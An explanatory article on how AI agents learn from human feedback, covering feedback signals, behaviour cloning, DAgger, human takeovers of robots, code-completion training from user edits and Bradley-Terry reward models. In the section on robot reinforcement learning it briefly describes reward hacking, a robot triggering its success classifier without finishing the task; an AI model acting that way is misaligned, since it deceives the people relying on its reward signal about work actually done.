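# How AI Agents Learn Knowledge and Preferences from Many People

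## How an agent learns from people, and which signals it can use

An AI agent is a computer system that answers questions or carries out tasks, such as a chatbot, a household robot or a program that books travel. Developers cannot specify in advance everything an agent should do, so they have it learn part of its behaviour from people. Anyone whose behaviour or judgment the agent learns from is a teacher, knowingly or not. Some teachers are raters, whom a company pays or recruits to judge the agent's output. Others are users, who use the agent for their own purposes and whose reactions may become training data. Learning methods differ in how much work they require from teachers and in whose mistakes the agent learns.

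### The learning loop

A tenant who has just moved out might ask an assistant used by thousands of people how long her landlord may keep the deposit. After it replies, she might thank it, rephrase the question, point out an error, press a thumbs-down button or simply close the window. The company that runs the assistant records some of these reactions and selects some of those records as training data. It then trains the assistant on that data and releases the new version to everyone. The tenant's reaction can therefore help shape the answers other people get, and their reactions can be used in the next round of training.

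Training changes the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its next action or word. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training also needs a measure of how good the agent's behaviour is. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, this measure is the reward, a number that scores each piece of behaviour. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. Nobody has a comparable formula for scoring advice to tenants, so developers estimate the reward from what people do.

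*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) breaks learning from human feedback into steps. A person watches the agent act and responds through an interface, which records a measurement such as a click, a sentence or a sensor reading. Software translates it into an update of the estimated reward, and training then adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward. What the agent learns therefore depends on how much the person knows, how tired they are, and what the interface lets them express. A footnote adds that a true reward may not exist where people's judgments are inconsistent and a matter of taste.

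### Knowledge and preferences

To answer the tenant's question, the assistant has two things to learn. The first is knowledge, which means what is true or how to do a task. Here, it might be that the law where she lives gives the landlord 14 days. The second is her preference, such as whether she wants only the number or also the statute and a draft letter to the landlord.

Now suppose the company shows two replies to 1,000 users, and 900 of them prefer a short, confident reply that gives the deadline as 30 days to a longer one that gives it as 14. If they chose it for its brevity, the vote comes close to settling the question of style, at least for those 900, because style depends on what users want. The deadline is set by statute and would be the same however they voted. Votes are evidence about a fact only to the extent that the voters have some way of knowing it, and people mostly ask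 about deposits because they don't. A majority can be very good evidence when its members are informed and err independently of one another, but if they share a misconception, the assistant will learn it from them.

In practice, a click mixes the two. The 900 may have liked the reply's brevity, its confident tone or, if they were landlords, the longer deadline. Training on their choice makes the whole reply more likely, including the wrong number. Developers who want the assistant to get the deadline right need a teacher who knows the law, or a check against the statute.

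### Weights and memory

An agent can keep what it has learned in two places. The first is its weights, the numbers inside the neural network, of which a large model has billions. Training on feedback changes many of them slightly. The main advantage is that the change reaches every user of the new version and carries over to questions nobody asked during training. But the change is hard to inspect, because no engineer can point to the weights that hold the deposit rule. Removing one teacher's mistake may also require training again without it.

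The second place is a stored memory, which consists of notes or records outside the network. The software searches these and gives the model what it finds along with the user's request. A note might give the deadline as 14 days and name the statute. People can read, correct or delete such a note, or restrict it to a single user. But a note has no effect unless the search finds it and the model uses it properly, and a false note in a memory shared by all users can spread immediately because no training run is needed. Memory suits particular facts and personal preferences, such as one user's liking for short answers, while weights suit general habits, such as how to lay out an explanation.

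### The signals

Researchers have trained agents on several kinds of human signal. In the simplest form of learning from demonstration, the agent copies what a person did. In a second approach, it infers the goal behind the behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to control theory in the 1960s and to the "inverse reinforcement learning" that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, which works backwards from good behaviour to the reward that would explain it. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework in which a human trainer shapes an agent by rewarding it directly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's choices between two clips of an agent's behaviour. That work led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which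 developers train a reward model to predict how people would score an output and then train the policy to score well on it. OpenAI applied RLHF to text, and it became a common way of training chatbots.

The table sets out the six main signals as they would look for the assistant.

| Signal | What the teacher must know and see | Cost to the teacher | How often it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
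| Demonstration: the person does the task and the agent copies it | How to do the task well; no need to see the agent's attempt | High | Rarely, mostly from paid experts | How bad the alternatives are; how to recover from mistakes an expert never makes |
| Correction: the person changes what the agent did or was about to do | The agent's attempt, and enough skill to repair it | Medium to high | When someone cares enough to fix the output | Whether the untouched parts were right or the person overlooked them |
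| Comparison: the person picks the better of two outputs | Both outputs, and enough knowledge to tell them apart | Low for short outputs, high for long ones | Whenever the developer asks | The reason, the size of the difference, and whether both were bad |
| Rating: a thumb, a star or a score for one output | One output, and a standard to hold it against | A second or two for a thumb | Possible after every answer, though many users will not bother | The reason, and what a better output would look like |
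| Written comment | The output, and words for what is wrong with it | Seconds to minutes | Seldom | Any fault the person did not notice; a ready-made score |
| Implicit feedback: behaviour that the person did not mean as a rating | Only their own purpose | Nothing extra | In almost every conversation | The cause: silence can follow a perfect answer or a useless one |

The time people need to give each kind of signal varies with the task more than the usual ranking suggests. For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree. A demonstration took them about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. Comparisons are quick when a glance is enough, but judging two researched answers takes longer. Five of the contractors supplied around half of the data, so their habits could influence the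 model about as much as those of the other 51 combined.

The kind of correction an agent asks for can change how people judge its work. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, corrected machine translations of TED talks. Each person rewrote 100 sentences and only marked the wrong words in another 100. Rewriting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. People left 26% of the sentences alone when marking, but only 0.3% when rewriting. Marking misses some errors, because nobody can mark a missing word or a wrong word order. But people also rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent, so an agent that treated every edited word as an error would rate its work much lower than the same people did when marking.

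*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a work on robots, recommends comparisons because a person who knows the task can judge two runs without being able to steer the machine, but it warns that each answer carries little information next to an expert demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) offers a proof that comparisons leave strictly less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. Both can be right, because the warning is about a single answer and the proof is about everything that comparisons could express. A teacher can rank any two behaviours, including two that start from different situations, while a demonstration or correction only compares a behaviour with others from the same starting point. Collecting all of those rankings would take a very large number of questions.

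Ratings and comparisons can also come from the same person in the same sitting. On *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website open to the public, users put a question to two unnamed models and read the replies side by side. They can react to individual messages or vote for one whole conversation, and the site reveals the models' names only after users give feedback. A user may approve of one model's message and still vote for the other model, so the two signals are not interchangeable.

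Unlike clicks, written comments can give the user's reasons. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised deliberately corrupted answers, and the revisions were consistently better when the model had a user's comment. Implicit feedback needs more interpretation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a classification with one positive kind, praise, and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. The paper describes this signal as noisy in its subtitle. If the tenant rephrases her question, for example, the cause may be a poor reply or her own poor first wording.

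*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving. No type did best in every task. Statements about whole classes of behaviour, the nearest thing in the experiment to a written comment, generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The teachers were also simulated, with software deriving their feedback from the true reward. The results therefore indicate how much information each type can carry, and feedback from human teachers may carry a good deal less.

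### One account of all the signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to read all of these signals as the same kind of evidence. A person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, and tends to pick options that lead to high reward:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best one. If two answers' rewards differ by one point, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. From choices alone, an agent can infer only the product of β and the difference in reward, so a person who picks the better answer 73% of the time may be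 careless, or the two answers may be almost equally good.

The signals differ in the options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen. In a demonstration, they are everything the person could have done, and with an off switch, they are pressing it or letting the machine carry on. The method also needs what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding, which translates each option into behaviour of the agent, because a reward function scores only behaviour, not sentences or buttons. For example, the comment "shorter, please" translates into the set of all short answers. The agent starts with a belief about which reward functions are plausible and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. It can combine different kinds of signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided the signals are independent given the reward function.

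The account helps when taking a person's words literally would mislead the agent. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said something else, and the formula includes that alternative. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work in a similar way. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner by how well it did relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Under this interpretation, the same answer may get more thumbs-down after an assistant improves, because its users have come to expect better.

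The model's weak point is that the developer has to guess which options the user was choosing from. A user who accepts a mediocre answer because she didn't know she could ask for another did not choose it over the alternative. The model also treats errors as random, but some users consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Fitting the formula to their choices would give a high β, and the developer would conclude, correctly, that they like confidence.

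### How much one comparison carries

Information theory limits how much an agent can learn from a teacher's choice between two answers. If each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a perfectly reliable choice gives 1 bit of information, as much as the outcome of a fair coin toss. If the teacher is right with probability p, the choice gives 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the remaining uncertainty. For p = 0.73, H(p) is 0.84 bit, so each choice gives about 0.16 bit. It therefore takes at least six or seven such choices to provide as much information as one perfectly reliable choice.

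The contractors in *WebGPT* agreed with one another 73% of the time, but their accuracy can't be read directly from that figure. If two raters are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then implies an accuracy of about 84%, and 0.37 bit of information per comparison. If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy may be far lower, and we couldn't tell from the agreement rate.

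A developer also has to choose a value for β, and setting it too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose the assistant is working out whether answer A is one point better than answer B or one point worse, and the teacher picks the worse answer by mistake. If β is 1, the mistake multiplies the odds of the wrong conclusion by 2.7. If β is 5, it multiplies them by 148, and a single mistake can make the assistant nearly certain of the wrong conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues proved the general version of this result. In simulated navigation tasks, they also estimated β for each kind of feedback from a short calibration round in which the teacher pursued a known goal. This worked clearly better than a fixed β of 1 when teachers were unreliable, but it did not help when teachers were systematically over-optimistic. A trial with seven people also suggested a benefit for demonstrations,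 which the researchers had deliberately made difficult with slippery controls, but found no difference for comparisons, which were easy. The trial was too small and its task too simple to establish how large the benefit is elsewhere.

A popular approach is to start with demonstrations and then fine-tune with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues' small navigation tests supported this order, since demonstrations were the most informative signal at the start and comparisons were better later. But in the experiments above, Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on the teacher. When people were unreliable, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both. A careless demonstrator chooses from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the goal, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that differ in a way that matters.

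### How the feedback tool shapes what people report

All of this assumes that people use the feedback button and that its meaning is clear. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found feedback forms in 32 of 40 popular products with generative AI features. Users could nearly always complain through these forms, but could give praise much less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both on the web but only complaints on a phone. The researchers then had 24 eBay employees assess a selection of the tools, and watched 13 eBay customers try a prototype form, each with an imagined problem such as an inaccurate or offensive answer.

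The customers disagreed about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated. Even when the thumbs appeared below a single generated item, some thought they rated that item and others thought they rated the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when a response combined text with recommended listings. People found it natural to use the thumbs for irrelevant or unhelpful answers, but for harmful content or a technical fault, some instead looked for a "report" option in the menus or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. A company that trains only on thumbs ratings may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

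The list of ready-made complaints also affects what users report. Forms that had such a list always covered the quality of the output, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Frik and colleagues warn that users may under-report concerns that aren't listed. Users can also misunderstand the listed options. People mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, while the designers also had harassment in mind. With one common button style, most participants thought they could tick only one complaint or weren't sure, so a second complaint might never have reached the company.

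eBay funded the two academic authors, employs the other two and reviewed the manuscript. The participants were all its own customers, aged 36 to 70, and nobody measured how many reports each design would bring in live use. Thirteen people are enough to establish that a thumb is ambiguous, though not how often the ambiguity spoils the data. If the tenant's answer contained a deadline, a draft letter and a link, her thumbs-down could concern any of the three, and the training record would hold a single negative mark against the whole reply.

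## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrations and corrections take more of the teacher's time than a click, but they show the agent what it should have done. The agent can also learn the teacher's mistakes from them.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The developer records what the teacher saw and did at every step, then trains the policy to predict the action from the situation. In a racing game, one recorded pair might be an image of the road and the position of the joystick. This is supervised learning, the same method that teaches software to label photographs. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

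L = − average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs

where s is the situation, a is the teacher's action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A pair contributes 0.11 to the average if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to do whatever the teacher did, whether or not it worked. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup as a skill that people can show more easily than they can specify.

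### How small errors grow

A cloned policy can predict the teacher's actions very well in the recorded situations and still fail when it acts alone, because its own actions determine what it sees next. A kart that steers slightly too far left reaches a spot where the teacher never drove. The policy has no examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Dean Pomerleau noticed the problem in 1988, when he trained a neural network to steer a van. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so his recordings did not show how to steer back after drifting away.

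*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering. The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and more laps from the person did not help, because most of them were alike. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations did not include jumps from right beside one.

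Ross and Bagnell had already proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the teacher in a situation the teacher would meet. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. Roughly, this is because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps.

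For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. The chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the policy would lose about 37 steps on average, rather than the one expected from its error rate alone. To lower the bound to 1, the developer would have to reduce ε to 0.0001.

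### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed that the teacher should label the situations the agent itself gets into. Their method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and works as follows:

1. The teacher does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task. In early rounds the teacher may control some of the steps.
3. For each situation that came up, the teacher gives the action she would have taken.
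4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. The developer trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5, and finally keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. At the game's rate of five steering decisions a second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of the teacher's time.

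For DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the numbers above, uTε is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. But if a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, which brings uTε back to 100. DAgger's guarantee is therefore strongest where a competent teacher could recover from a mistake, as a driver can after a bad turn. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε is the error rate in the situations the agent reaches, which may be harder to learn than the ones the teacher meets.

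### When cloning is enough

DAgger needs a teacher who is available in every round of training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in some cases cloning can avoid the penalty for long tasks without further help from the teacher. They measured error as the share of runs in which the agent ever departs from the teacher's choices, instead of the share of steps. Until its first departure, the agent encounters the same situations the teacher would, so there is no drift to account for. If it departs in 5% of runs, it can lose at most 5% of the highest possible reward. With the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations required to reach that 5% does not have to grow with the length of the task.

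The result holds if the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the network can reproduce her behaviour, and the same network parameters serve every step. The total reward for a run must also stay the same as tasks get longer, as when a run either succeeds or fails. If each step earns a separate reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, about as it does for DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, labelling the agent's own situations cannot improve on cloning in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with task length.

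Real systems often break one of the conditions. The kart policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to capture everything a person does when driving. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) analyses this kind of error, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove.

Robots raise another difficulty, because their commands are usually continuous. A policy that sets a motor's force will nearly always be slightly off, even though one that only chooses between left and right can match the teacher exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In a simulated system they designed to be hard, the learned policies eventually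 did worse than random commands. This is a worst case, though, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous commands.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Another remedy is to have the policy choose a "chunk" of several actions at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. With chunks of eight actions, a task of 100 steps needs only 13 decisions. But the robot cannot react to anything new until it finishes a chunk.

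### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

Labelling every situation is awkward on a physical robot, because the teacher has to name the right command for an arm she isn't moving. In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, she watches the robot, takes control only when it is doing badly, and hands control back once she has corrected it. The developer adds the steps she controlled to the training data and trains the policy as before. This produces examples of recovery, which ordinary demonstrations lack, but she has to watch all the time and notice problems early enough to correct them.

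In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined takeovers with learning by trial and error. To train their system, HIL-SERL, an operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on these examples detects when the task is finished and gives the robot a reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

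The software adds each takeover step to two collections, one of human data and one of the robot's experience. The robot's own steps go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from both collections, so the relatively few human steps have a large influence. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly rescuing the robot with long takeovers that end in success, because the robot can then overrate situations from which it would have failed alone.

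The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on six of the tasks. Both methods had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Robot training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
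| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HG-DAgger averaged 54% over all ten tasks with takeovers. Each percentage comes from 100 trials, and even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The hours include computation and planned pauses, so they do not measure how long the operator steered. But someone supervises the robot during training, so the human work may take nearly the full training time.

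Extra demonstrations did not replace the takeovers. When Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations and let it practise without takeovers, it succeeded in 48% of memory card trials and none of the dashboard trials.

In *π*0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) used corrections to improve a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its method, RECAP, trains the model on the robot's own attempts as well as people's corrections. The robot folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how much work the robot completed and roughly halved its failure rate. These are relative figures, and a drop in failures from 40% to 20% would matter much more to a customer than one from 4% to 2%.

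More recent work tries to help robots learn more from each takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) covers five tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects, and starts each with 20 successful demonstrations. It measures how much the person intervenes as well as how often the robot succeeds alone, so it can show whether a method saves human effort. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier methods for making the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, even though a task can be split into stages.

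### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

A warehouse may have hundreds of robots, too many for each to have its own supervisor. Companies such as Amazon and Waymo already let machines that get stuck call remote staff. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors' attention among robots that all run the same policy, which learns each time a supervisor takes over. They call this setting interactive fleet learning.

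At each step, their software gives every robot a priority score. A supervisor who starts helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. Free supervisors then go to the unassisted robots with the highest scores, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help. The best-performing version gives top priority to robots that can't continue, such as those that have fallen over. It then prioritizes robots whose policy is uncertain what to do, followed by robots that are likely to fail soon. But at the start of training it leaves fallen robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that they would probably fall again and the supervisors' time is better spent on demonstrating.

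Hoque and colleagues measure the result by the return on human effort:

return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time)

Human time goes up by one unit for every hundred steps a supervisor spends helping a robot. Suppose 10 supervisors help 100 robots for a total of 20,000 steps, and the fleet completes 5,000 tasks with a reward of 1 each. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 201, or about 2.5. If the fleet completed as many tasks with half the help, the return would be about 5. The formula leaves out time spent waiting or working out what has gone wrong. The underlying model assumes that supervisors all act alike, know the state of every robot and can switch between robots instantly.

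In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors that were themselves trained programs, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With two human supervisors and four real robot arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues think one reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy that learns from them becomes uncertain about which push to make and requests help, although either push would work.

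### Written examples and users' edits

Fine-tuning a language model on written examples is also behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. To train the tenant's assistant, a company might pay a housing lawyer to write example answers. Training would then make the model more likely to produce each token she wrote, given the question and what she had written before it.

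The assistant can still drift, because in use it continues its own text instead of the lawyer's. Once it has written "30 days" for a 14-day deadline, it has to continue an answer that she would never have begun. Foster and colleagues' conditions fit language models better than robots in one respect, since tokens are discrete and the same network produces all of them. But a lawyer may answer the same question differently on different days. In simplified tests with generated text, Foster and colleagues found that length made little difference, although the results were less clear-cut than in the walking and Atari tasks.

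Users also produce written examples when they fix an agent's output. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the work of programmers at Tencent Cloud. Their tool, CodeBuddy, had more than 10,000 daily users, who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day, for a daily total of about 2.7 million.

For each request, Echo stores the code before and after the cursor. It tracks what is written between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. It then treats the code in the gap as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted the tool's suggestion, repaired it or typed everything herself. The examples therefore come from situations the deployed agent is used in, often with its own earlier code on the screen, which makes Echo more like DAgger than like training on a fixed set of expert answers.

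The programmer may have written 20 lines by the time she moves on, so another language model cuts the text down to what a single suggestion should have contained. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords, personal data and malicious patterns. For every ten examples that contained code, the team included one where the tool should have suggested nothing, because a higher share made the model suggest code too rarely. They then fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 50,000 examples, using the cloning loss, which uses only the final code and not the suggestion the programmer rejected.

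Over five months, while the team kept refining this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code that came from the tool rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. That share is the better measure of how much typing the tool saved, because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestions in difficult cases. Both figures also rose among users outside the company, acceptance from 25.0% to 37.6% and the tool's share of the code from 36.1% to 40.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own staff.

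Dong and colleagues compared Echo with a model trained on older static data, not with one given 50,000 other examples cleaned in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from users' edits. Acceptance also doesn't show that the code was correct. The researchers acknowledge that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, which the model would learn as the right answer.

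### Mediocre and inconsistent teachers

Cloning treats every recorded action as correct, which causes problems even when all the teachers are competent. Suppose half of the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and minimises the squared error learns the average and drives into the tree. A policy that gives left and right a probability of 50% each avoids this if it sticks to its choice, but if it chooses again at every step, it may waver until it hits the tree. Choosing actions in chunks helps it commit to one route. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, can represent several distinct routes. But conflicting routes are not always the main problem. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations for the memory card task, and it succeeded in 27% of trials, about as often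 as HG-DAgger.

The clone also copies its teachers' errors. If one operator in five pushes the card in at an angle, the policy that fits the data best does the same about a fifth of the time. Always taking the most common action removes rare, scattered mistakes but preserves any that most operators share. Inconsistency between demonstrations slows learning too. Halving Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall takes twice as many demonstrations if the teacher is perfectly consistent, but can take four times as many if not.

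Developers can filter out bad examples before training. Echo does this with its checks, and it also reduces the share of code to which a language model assigns very low probability, since such code is often a large pasted block. But an expert's unusual fix may also get a low probability, even though it may be what the model needs to learn. Dong and colleagues did not report results without the filters, so their results don't show how much filtering helped.

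Another option is to keep all the examples and give more weight to actions that led to good outcomes. Each term log π(a | s) in the cloning loss gets its own weight. RECAP uses a related method. It estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the robot's average result in that situation. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time from some position, and a movement raises its chances to 80%, the movement has an advantage of 0.2. The model receives this information during training, so it can learn from poor actions without treating them as good ones. A lucky outcome can still make a poor action look good. Physical Intelligence reported gains for the complete method, including the new corrections and practice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using outcomes.

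The best evidence here is for adding reinforcement learning. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it raised average success from 54% to 100% with about the same amount of human correction. It also cut the average time per attempt from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds compared with learning from human examples alone. HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, which favors finishing sooner. If a reward of 1 loses 1% of its value per step, it is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. Luo and colleagues argue that the advantage over copying grows as human corrections get worse, but their main comparison supports this only indirectly because it did not vary the quality of the human data.

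Even with reinforcement learning, the robot needed human teachers. In the three tasks where Luo and colleagues tested it without any demonstrations or takeovers, it failed every trial. Reinforcement learning also depends on a reliable way to recognise success. The team's classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, but they sometimes had to collect extra examples to correct false alarms. Otherwise the robot could learn to trigger the reward without finishing the task, a form of reward hacking. A camera can be used to check whether a memory card is in its slot, but there is no such test for advice to a tenant, so her assistant would need a reward model.

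## Learning preferences from comparisons, with as few questions as possible

A reward model for the tenant's assistant has to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a score for any answer, including ones nobody has compared. Most methods do this with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With two answers, A and B, and the reliability β set to 1, Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices becomes

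P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

β can be set to 1 because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding five points to every answer's reward would not change the predictions. The model predicts that people choose A half the time when the rewards are equal, 73% of the time when A's is higher by 1.0, 88% when it is higher by 2.0, and 95% when it is higher by 3.0. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

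The model assumes that all answers lie on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when they judge one pair by accuracy and another by length. It also gives the same gap of 1.0 between the scores of A and B whether each rater picks A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick A.

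### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a "head" that outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, using the loss

L = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, and so predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. Differentiating the loss shows that training should raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's, both in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to her choice.

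With a step size of 0.5, if she chooses A, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13. The scores become 2.13 and 0.87, and the predicted probability of A rises to 78%. If she chooses B instead, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.37. The gap between the scores shrinks to 0.27, and the predicted probability of A falls to 57%. The less expected choice moves the scores nearly three times as far. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the updates cancel out on average and the gap stays at 1.0.

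A real reward model computes every answer's score from the same network weights, so training on one choice also changes the scores of similar answers. This lets the model learn to score millions of possible answers from a few thousand choices, but it also means that a rater's mistake affects the scores of similar answers.

### From game clips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted this model to people's choices between clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the clips equally good. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

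With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 choices each, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 choices, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

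Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to allow for slips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 5 means that a rater picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time, but a bored rater can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They assumed that 10% of choices were random. This raises the predicted chance of a wrong choice at a gap of 5 to nearly 6% and cuts the loss from such a choice from 5.0 to 2.9, so a slip distorts the scores less.

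OpenAI then used the approach to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the resulting models InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

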